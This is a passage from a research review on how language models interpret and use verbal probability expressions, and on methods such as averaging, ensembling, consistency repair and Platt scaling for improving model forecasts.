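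The abstract reports a "systematic upward bias for negative expressions", which is a stronger claim than the tests support. Models gave higher numbers than people for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable" (p < 0.01), but also for positive words such as "likely" and "probable". The upward shift averaged 2.1 points more for negative words (p of about 0.05 in one test and 0.067 in another), and the median difference was only 0.9 points. Petridis and colleagues call this asymmetry suggestive in the body of the study. The asymmetry and the gaps in the table together imply that models put negative words very roughly 5 points higher than people do, and positive words about 3 points higher.

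A second prompt asked for a short explanation with the number. Most models' answers became more consistent but no closer to the human averages, and the asymmetry between negative and positive words was no longer significant. Some models gave confused answers. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave "impossible" 50% because it had no context, and once gave it 90%. The small open model gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" 1% because it estimated how likely someone was to type the prompt.

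Several larger models, including GPT-5.4, gave more varied numbers for "possible" when they had to explain their answers, though their numbers for most other words barely varied. Both meanings of "possible" may have come up in the explanations, but ten answers per model are too few to check whether the numbers fall into two groups.

### From a number to a word and back

A model could interpret every likelihood word as people do and still use the words inconsistently. To test for this, Petridis and colleagues drew 30 random numbers between 0 and 100 and asked each model for a word or short phrase that described each probability. In a separate query, they asked the same model what number that phrase meant. They repeated this process five times for each number and measured the average distance between the original number and the one the model gave back.

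A model that always came back with 50 would have an average error of 25 points. Even a perfectly consistent model has some error if it uses only a few phrases. Suppose it can return only $k$ different numbers, evenly spaced. Each then covers a range of $100/k$ points, and the average distance from the middle of a range is a quarter of its width:

$$\text{smallest possible error}=\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{100}{k}=\frac{25}{k}.$$

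With five phrases, for example, the error is at least 5 points. Some of the results were:

| Model | Different numbers returned | Smallest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
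| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Larger models were much more consistent than smaller ones from the same developer. Some of the difference came from word choice. GPT-5.4 nearly always picked the same phrase for the same number, while Gemma 4 8B picked about three different phrases in five tries. Four models did worse than always answering 50, but only Mistral 7B's answers were clearly no better than random pairing. Llama 3 8B was a borderline case.

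The round trip gives a rough estimate of the accuracy lost when one copy of a model passes its forecast to another in words. If the original number was the right probability, the expected Brier score worsens by the average squared error. Since this is at least the square of the average error, the loss is at least 0.002 for GPT-5.5 and 0.023 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Real forecasts are less evenly spread than the random numbers in this test, so the actual loss could differ.

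### When a model's own belief changes the meaning

In a news report, likelihood words usually describe what someone else thinks. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether models can keep a speaker's confidence separate from the models' own.

One study first gave ten models statements that nobody could check, such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and asked how probable Maria thought it was. Seven of the models matched the typical answers of 94 people better than the average individual did. The study then used trivia, such as "Maria believes it is possible that the capital of Peru is Lima". The model's answer should still reflect Maria's confidence, even though the model has learned that Lima is the capital.

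The models often gave the same expression a lower number when the statement was false than when it was true. This gap averaged 7.0 points for the six best models and was much smaller for people. For "possible", the models' gap was 49.5 points. If this figure is also an average over the six models, the word accounts for about half of the overall gap, since there were only 14 expressions. On another 400 statements, taken from school science questions, nine of the ten models showed a significant gap.

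Interpreting likelihood words in light of its own beliefs can distort a model's forecasts, because its beliefs about current events may be out of date. For example, if a model's training text ends while interest rates are falling and it then reads that analysts call a rise "possible", it may take them to mean 20% when they meant 50%. A forecaster should combine its own view with the analysts' view, but a model that also uses its own view to interpret the analysts' words counts that view twice.

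All ten models are now old. Petridis and colleagues tested newer models, but gave them the likelihood words without any statement, so their test can't show whether newer models still have this problem.

People's interpretations also depend on context, though in other ways. According to the review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people read the same expression as a higher probability when the event is common or when its consequences are severe. For example, "a flood is likely" may suggest a higher number than "a shower is likely" if the two are equally common.

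Earlier studies found less agreement between models and people. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) had models choose between a suitable and an unsuitable likelihood word for a sentence, and GPT-2 did no better than chance. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with Fagen-Ulmschneider's 123 respondents in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. GPT-4 differed significantly from people on 12 of 17 expressions, and GPT-3.5 on 11. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points from the human median, but its medians for "highly likely" and "almost certain" matched the human ones.

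Tang and colleagues also asked the questions in Chinese. Most answers changed little, but GPT-4's median for "we doubt" moved by 40 points and GPT-3.5's by 65. This may be because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", which implies nearly the opposite probability.

A model that puts the right number on a likelihood word may still be unable to reason with it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* tested 29 mostly open models on questions such as whether someone who is "probably" going to a party "might" be there. Many models leaned towards yes or no whatever the question, so the benchmark scores each model by its accuracy on questions where yes is right or on questions where no is right, whichever is lower. Only nine models beat chance. Replacing "incorrect" with "not correct" changed accuracy by up to 64 percentage points.

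### What models mean by the words they write

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tried to measure how often a model is right when it uses an expression such as "very likely", which can't be learned by asking the model what the expression means. They had models answer science, maths, medical and general knowledge questions in words that expressed their uncertainty, and recorded which expressions appeared and whether each answer was right.

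They then fitted a value $c_i$ between 0 and 1 to each expression. If an answer contains several expressions, its confidence $c$ is the average of their values. With $z=1$ for a right answer and $z=0$ for a wrong one, the method looks for the values that minimise the average of

$$-z\log c-(1-z)\log(1-c).$$

When an expression always appears alone, its best value is the share of answers using it that were right. If 17 of 20 answers with "very likely" are right, "very likely" gets a value of 0.85. Many expressions are rare, so the method adds a small penalty that pulls the values of similar expressions towards each other.

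For comparison, Duan and colleagues compiled human values for 115 expressions from earlier studies. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o on science exam questions:

| Expression | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| confident | 0.839 | 0.900 |
| I think | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| almost certain | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| very likely | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| likely | 0.000 | 0.655 |

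At face value, GPT-4o was right about a third of the time when it wrote "very likely" and never when it wrote "likely". This is hard to believe, but very few answers may have contained "likely", so one or two mistakes could have produced a value near zero.

All eleven GPT-4o values that Duan and colleagues list are multiples of 1/31 (0.839 is 26/31, for example, and 0.355 is 11/31). Ranks spaced evenly from 0 to 1 would produce this pattern, and fitted probabilities would be very unlikely to show it by chance. If the values are ranks, the zero for "likely" means only that the word ranked last.

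The penalty for differences between similar expressions also has a weakness, because it measures similarity by shared three-character sequences (if "3-gram" has its usual meaning for single words). This makes "likely" closer to "unlikely" (four of six sequences shared) than to "very likely" (four of nine). The penalty is small, but it has the most influence on rare expressions, the ones it is supposed to help.

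The ranking of the phrases is still informative. On science questions, "very likely" is a weaker sign that GPT-4o is right than "I think" or "confident", apparently because the model uses it when it is quite uncertain. The fitted values also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the human values did. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer to school maths problems, the human values gave the right answer more confidence only 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The fitted values did so about 60% of the time.

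None of these values should be applied to forecasts. A fitted value depends on the questions as well as the word. If a model wrote "very likely" in every answer, the value would be its accuracy on those questions. Science exam questions also have settled answers, so a hedge describes only what the model doesn't know, whereas in a forecast "very likely" may be the right answer even for someone who knows everything that can be known.

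Models can also change the likelihood words in texts they rewrite. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that models distort how certain a text sounds, even when the new version is about as long as the original. Many forecasting bots summarise the news first, so a reporter's "may" could change before the bot makes its forecast.

### Chance of success or chance of failure

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* found that models' advice can depend on whether a prompt gives the chance of success or of failure. The paper also includes a larger experiment, in which seven models read 240 invented scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, and had to answer yes, no or "uncertain" to a proposed action. One version of a scenario gave the chance of a good outcome, such as 60%, and another gave the chance of not getting it, such as 40%.

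The answer changed in 32.4% of cases, but it switched directly between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain". The most common was from "uncertain" to "no" when the prompt gave the chance of failure. GPT-4o mini changed its answer 63% of the time, and the other six models changed theirs between 22% and 33% of the time.

The models also rated the action as riskier when the question gave the chance of failure rather than the chance of success. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% but only 0.11 when it was 80%.

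"Likely to fail" and "unlikely to succeed" don't express the same probability. If "likely" means 70% and "unlikely" means 15%, a plan has a 30% chance of success under the first phrase and a 15% chance under the second. For the models that Petridis and colleagues tested, the difference would be only about 4 points. A model could therefore use the two phrases interchangeably even though its readers interpret them differently.

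### What a misread word costs

Suppose a model means 51% when it writes "possible", and a reader takes it to mean 37%. If 51% is the right probability, the formula for the expected penalty gives

$$(0.51-0.37)^2\approx0.02.$$

That is as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and superforecasters, though it applies only to forecasts that use this word. For "unlikely", a difference of 5 percentage points adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, which hardly matters.

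But few readers are average. If readers' interpretations have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the average penalty is

$$(0.51-m)^2+s^2.$$

In Spedden and Ryan's survey, the mean for "possible" was 0.43 and the standard deviation was between 0.22 and 0.27, depending on the order of the questions. The average penalty is then 0.06 to 0.08, almost all of it from the spread in people's answers. Even for "probable", the spread alone would add 0.03 to 0.07. These figures come from one small survey about cancer risks, but they suggest that disagreement among people is a bigger problem than the average difference between people and models. Many readers would still misunderstand a model that matched the human averages.

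Most of the evidence on likelihood words concerns words in isolation, factual questions or invented scenarios. No published experiment seems to have swapped likelihood words in questions about current events, or in the news supplied with them, and measured how far the forecast moves.

For an average human reader, changing "analysts say a rate rise is likely" to "analysts say a rate rise is possible" lowers the analysts' apparent forecast by about 30 points. It is hard to guess how much the same change would lower a model's own forecast. The closest evidence is the *Hearsay or Fact?* experiment, in which presenting information as hearsay instead of fact reduced its effect on forecasts by only 2 to 5 points. However, that experiment changed the source of a claim without changing its stated likelihood.

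Swapping the words in the question itself would be harder to interpret, because it can change the question's meaning. A model should answer yes to "Is it possible that the Fed will raise rates?" at almost any probability, but to "Is it likely?" only above some threshold. A model that answers yes to both may be giving the same forecast each time.

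## Ways to correct for cutoff and wording effects

Most corrections that researchers have tested adjust the model's forecasts afterwards, without changing the model itself. The simplest is to ask the same question several times and average the answers.

### Averaging several runs

For $n$ forecasts $p_1,\dots,p_n$ of the same event, with average $\bar p$ and outcome $o$,

$$(\bar p-o)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

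The Brier score of an averaged forecast equals the average Brier score of the separate forecasts minus their variance. For example, forecasts of 0% and 100% for the same event have an average score of 0.5 whether or not the event happens, while their average, 50%, scores 0.25.

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) ran their search-based forecasting system ten times on each question in a ForecastBench set. Taking the mean of the ten forecasts improved the score from 0.1182 for a single forecast to 0.1140, and taking the median improved it to 0.1138. On a larger set of betting questions, most of the gain came from the first five runs. This is expected if runs vary at random, because averaging $n$ runs removes a share $1-1/n$ of the scatter, or 80% with five runs and 90% with ten. In the ForecastBench experiment by Yuan and colleagues, ten runs of GPT-5.1 improved the score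 more, by 0.010, because its single forecasts varied more.

Having a model combine the forecasts can be worse than taking their mean. When Alur and colleagues had a model read all ten forecasts and write a final one, it scored 0.1168, apparently because it gave too much weight to outliers. A version that could run extra searches to settle disagreements, and replaced the mean only when it was highly confident, scored 0.1125, only 0.0015 better than the mean.

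Averaging can't remove an error that all the runs share. If a model wrongly assumes it is July, every run will overestimate the time left before a December deadline, and the averaged forecast will have the same error. The same is true of an outdated interest rate or a misunderstood question.

Averaging a model's answers over different wordings of a question should remove some of the errors that a particular wording causes. In Potash's experiment, averaging removed most of GLM 5.3's inconsistency but little of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Potash measured only consistency, so the effect on forecast accuracy is untested.

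### Averaging different models

Different models might make different mistakes. In an early test of this, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) combined the forecasts of twelve models without giving them any news. According to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), the models' median forecast was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people. But the test used only 31 questions, too few to rule out a considerable difference.

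Averaging models' forecasts helps only if their mistakes differ, and the mistakes differ less on events after the cutoff. For the six models that Li, Li and Cong tested on Polymarket questions, the average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.42 on the earlier questions and 0.62 on the later ones. Some of this correlation comes from chance in how events turn out, which affects every model's errors. Even two perfect forecasters would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would give identical probabilities. The increase suggests that the models' forecasts became more alike, which would leave less error for averaging to remove, but it doesn't prove that the models share more mistakes.

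Pairs of Claude models made more similar errors than pairs of one Claude and one Qwen model, which is a reason to combine models from different developers. But adding a weaker model can cancel the benefit. On the later questions, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 and the larger Qwen model 0.210, an average of 0.1965. By the formula above, averaging their forecasts beats using Opus alone only if the spread is more than 0.0135, so the two forecasts must differ by more than about 23 percentage points (root mean square). Li, Li and Cong don't report whether the forecasts differed by that much.

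The choice of forecasters mattered a lot in the summer 2026 FutureEval tournament. Wilson reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The latter score is like giving a 53% chance to an outcome that the professionals give 60%. Every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the team of the ten best. The weak bots' errors apparently don't cancel out, perhaps because many of these bots miss the same news or hedge in the same way.

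Test questions that are too old can easily lead someone to choose the wrong models, because high scores partly reflect memorized answers. Douven asked 15 models about 254 questions from Manifold, without web search. The large commercial models' advantage over small ones that run on an ordinary computer shrank from 35.8% to 8.9% when Douven kept only questions that resolved after all the models' cutoffs.

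Douven also fitted a logistic regression that gives each model its own weight, using 160 older questions. It did better than every individual model and every simple average on 94 questions from after the cutoffs. This is encouraging because some models could have remembered answers to the older questions, which should have made the weights less suitable for new ones, though 94 questions is a small test.

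Combining a model's forecast with a market price may improve it more than combining it with another model's forecast. On 1,610 betting questions, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111 (lower is better), while a mixture with about one-third of the weight on the system scored 0.106. Adding the price didn't help on ForecastBench's market questions, where the system was already well ahead of the market (0.075 against 0.097) and the mixture scored 0.079.

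### Making related forecasts agree

The model in the earlier example gives a 0.60 chance of a Federal Reserve rate rise and a 0.55 chance of no rise. The second answer implies a 0.45 chance of a rise. Averaging 0.60 and 0.45 gives 0.525 for a rise and leaves 0.475 for no rise. This removes the contradiction but doesn't show which of the two original answers was better.

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that makes this kind of repair automatically. It writes related questions, gets a forecast for each from an ordinary model, and finds the prices that would give a trader the largest guaranteed profit, as in their consistency measure. It then returns the new price for the original question. In the Fed example, that price is 0.526, almost the same as the result of simple averaging.

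Repaired forecasts can still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. The program uses the first two numbers to change the first forecast to about 0.55, and the last two to change the second to about 0.65, so the two forecasts still differ by 0.10. Repeating the repair on its own output helps, but when each repair uses a pair of questions, every round can double the number of forecasts needed, so four rounds can take 16.

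In tests with GPT-4o mini, the program made forecasts more consistent on the checks it repaired. The gain was largest for negation and smaller for paraphrases, and it grew with more rounds. But Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy or in consistency on other checks.

The GPT-5.1 forecasts of Yuan and colleagues help to explain why. Given their Brier scores on the original and negated questions (0.152 and 0.176) and the mean squared mismatch (0.047), averaging each forecast with the one implied by its negation would score

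$$\frac{0.152+0.176}{2}-\frac{0.047}{4}\approx0.152,$$

which is no better than using the original forecast alone. Asking the original question twice and averaging would score about 0.146, judging by how much ten runs helped. Negated questions are a good way to detect inconsistency, but for this model they were a poor way to spend a second forecast.

Yuan and colleagues also tested more ambitious corrections. They grouped each question with about six related ones, such as its negation, other possible outcomes, and stricter or looser versions. The most elaborate method trains a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to produce new forecasts from all the forecasts in a set and GPT-5.1's reasoning for each. The training rewards accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. The table also includes three variants of this method.

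| Method | Brier score | Mean squared mismatch between question and negation |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-5.1 forecast | 0.152 | 0.047 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.142 | 0.011 |
| Smallest change that removes all contradictions | 0.147 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile its forecasts | 0.158 | 0 |
| Trained model | 0.138 | 0.005 |
| Trained model, no reward for consistency | 0.137 | 0.022 |
| Trained model, without GPT-5.1's reasoning | 0.148 | 0.007 |
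| Trained model, ten runs of one question instead of related questions | 0.138 | 0.013 |

Telling GPT-5.1 to reconcile its forecasts removed the contradictions but made the forecasts worse. People who ask a chatbot to make its forecasts consistent shouldn't expect that to improve their accuracy.

The trained model was 9.3% more accurate than a single forecast and nearly closed the gap between the two wordings, scoring 0.138 on the original questions and 0.141 on the negated ones. Consistency seems to have contributed little to the gain in accuracy, because the trained model did just as well without a reward for consistency, or when it read ten runs of one question. GPT-5.1's reasoning mattered most. The trained model's improvement over a plain average of ten runs was not significant (p = 0.21).

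The trained model's data also included about a year of resolved ForecastBench questions. Part of its gain may come from training on similar questions, and the gain could be smaller on other kinds. Most users can't train a model, but averaging ten runs gives them about 70% of the improvement.

### Moving forecasts away from 50%

Models often hedge. Alur and colleagues describe them giving 60% to events that deserve something like 85%. A common remedy, *Platt scaling*, changes a forecast $p$ to $\hat p$ by the rule

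$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b.$$

If $a$ is greater than 1, forecasts move away from 50%. $b$ moves all forecasts up or down, which can correct a general bias toward yes or no. Testers usually fit both numbers to questions whose outcomes they know. Alur and colleagues instead fixed $a$ at $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, a value from earlier theoretical work, and $b$ at 0. With these values, 60% becomes 67%, 90% becomes 98%, 30% becomes 19%, and 50% stays the same.

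This improved the Brier score of their ten-run average from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The table compares three fitted corrections on the same questions. The fits in the middle column used the other questions in the same set, and those in the last column used an older set that Halawi and colleagues had published.

| Correction | Fitted to the same set | Fitted to older questions |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
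| Isotonic regression (any rising curve) | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Platt scaling lost about half its benefit when Alur and colleagues fitted it on the older questions and applied it to newer ones, and isotonic regression lost nearly all of its benefit. The fixed rule did better than any of the methods fitted this way.

But the fixed rule slightly worsened GPT-5.1's forecasts when Yuan and colleagues applied it, raising the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.154. Their study and Alur and colleagues' study share an author and both used ForecastBench questions, so the difference in results probably comes from the forecasts. Alur and colleagues mostly used OpenAI's o3 and corrected an average of ten runs, while Yuan and colleagues seem to have corrected single forecasts. Averaging makes forecasts less extreme, which leaves more hedging to correct. GPT-5.1 may also hedge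 less than o3.

Correcting a forecast that doesn't need it makes it less accurate. If 60% was right, changing it to 67% worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.005, which is most of the average improvement Alur and colleagues got. The rule also worsens any forecast on the wrong side of 50%, because it moves forecasts further from 50%.

The rule can also magnify contradictions. It turns the Fed forecasts of 0.60 and 0.55 into 0.67 and 0.59, which add up to 125% instead of 115%. In Yuan and colleagues' data, the mean squared mismatch rose from 0.047 to 0.076. It therefore makes sense to reconcile the two forecasts before recalibrating them, though nobody seems to have tested this order. With $b=0$, two forecasts that add up to 100% still do after recalibration.

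A more flexible version fits a separate adjustment for each source of questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does this for nine sources in ForecastBench and shrinks the adjustments towards zero to limit overfitting. It warns that its estimates of the benefit may be optimistic, because the fitting data can still include forecasts for other dates on the same question.

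A rule fitted to correct a model's forecasts may work poorly on questions from after the cutoff or with a different prompt. On questions from before the cutoff, the model may be confident because it remembers the answer, so a rule fitted to those questions would leave its forecasts on new ones overconfident. Changing the instructions can also change how far the forecasts are from 50%. It would therefore be prudent to refit the rule on post-cutoff questions whenever the model or the prompt changes, although this advice has not been tested.

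### What to state and what to record

To get a forecast about the Fed, a user could ask: "Today is 5 December 2026. What is the probability, as a percentage, that the Federal Reserve will announce a higher target range for interest rates at its meeting of 8–9 December 2026?" Asking this in about five separate conversations and averaging the answers should give most of the benefit of repetition.

Stating today's date in the prompt is an easy precaution, because a model that assumes the wrong date can badly misjudge a question with a deadline. Both Yuan and colleagues and Douven included a date in their prompts, but no experiment seems to have tested whether doing so makes forecasts more accurate. It also makes sense to state whether the event has already happened, since the model can't tell that from the date alone.

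**Dated news.** The evidence for letting a model search is much stronger. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran their system on open betting markets, with market prices hidden. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without (lower is better). Without search, it did far worse than if it had always answered 50%. These markets closed within days, so recent news probably mattered more than usual. Pasting in articles has helped much less in other tests, and a model that can search well should probably choose its own articles. Putting a publication date on each article is untested, but it may help the model notice when a report is out of date. Keeping a list of the articles lets researchers check later whether a forecast changed because the news changed.

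GPT-5.1's forecasts were clearly worse on negated questions, so at least with that model, it is better to ask whether something will happen than whether it won't. Yuan and colleagues' prompt lists the forecast date, the deadline, the question and the rules for deciding the answer separately, and tells the model to follow the rules if they conflict with the question. They didn't test this layout against a simpler one. Spelling out abbreviations might have prevented the confusion between an academic programme and a trucking show, but this is also untested. Users who plan to repeat a forecast should save the full text of the question and instructions, because rewording them can change the forecast by several points.

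Asking the model for a number instead of a word makes its forecast less ambiguous. Readers disagree so much about what "possible" means that the word alone can add 0.06 or more to the expected Brier score. Asking for "the probability that the answer is yes" also avoids the confusion that a yes/no answer with a separate "confidence" can cause.

A record of a forecast needs the exact model version, not just "Claude" or "Claude Opus". In the Polymarket study, for example, Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1. Li, Li and Cong list each model's exact identifier, such as claude-opus-4-1-20250805, because developers withdraw old versions. A useful record also includes the date of the forecast, whether search was on, the number of runs, and the original numbers before any averaging or recalibration, which are needed to check later whether the correction helped.
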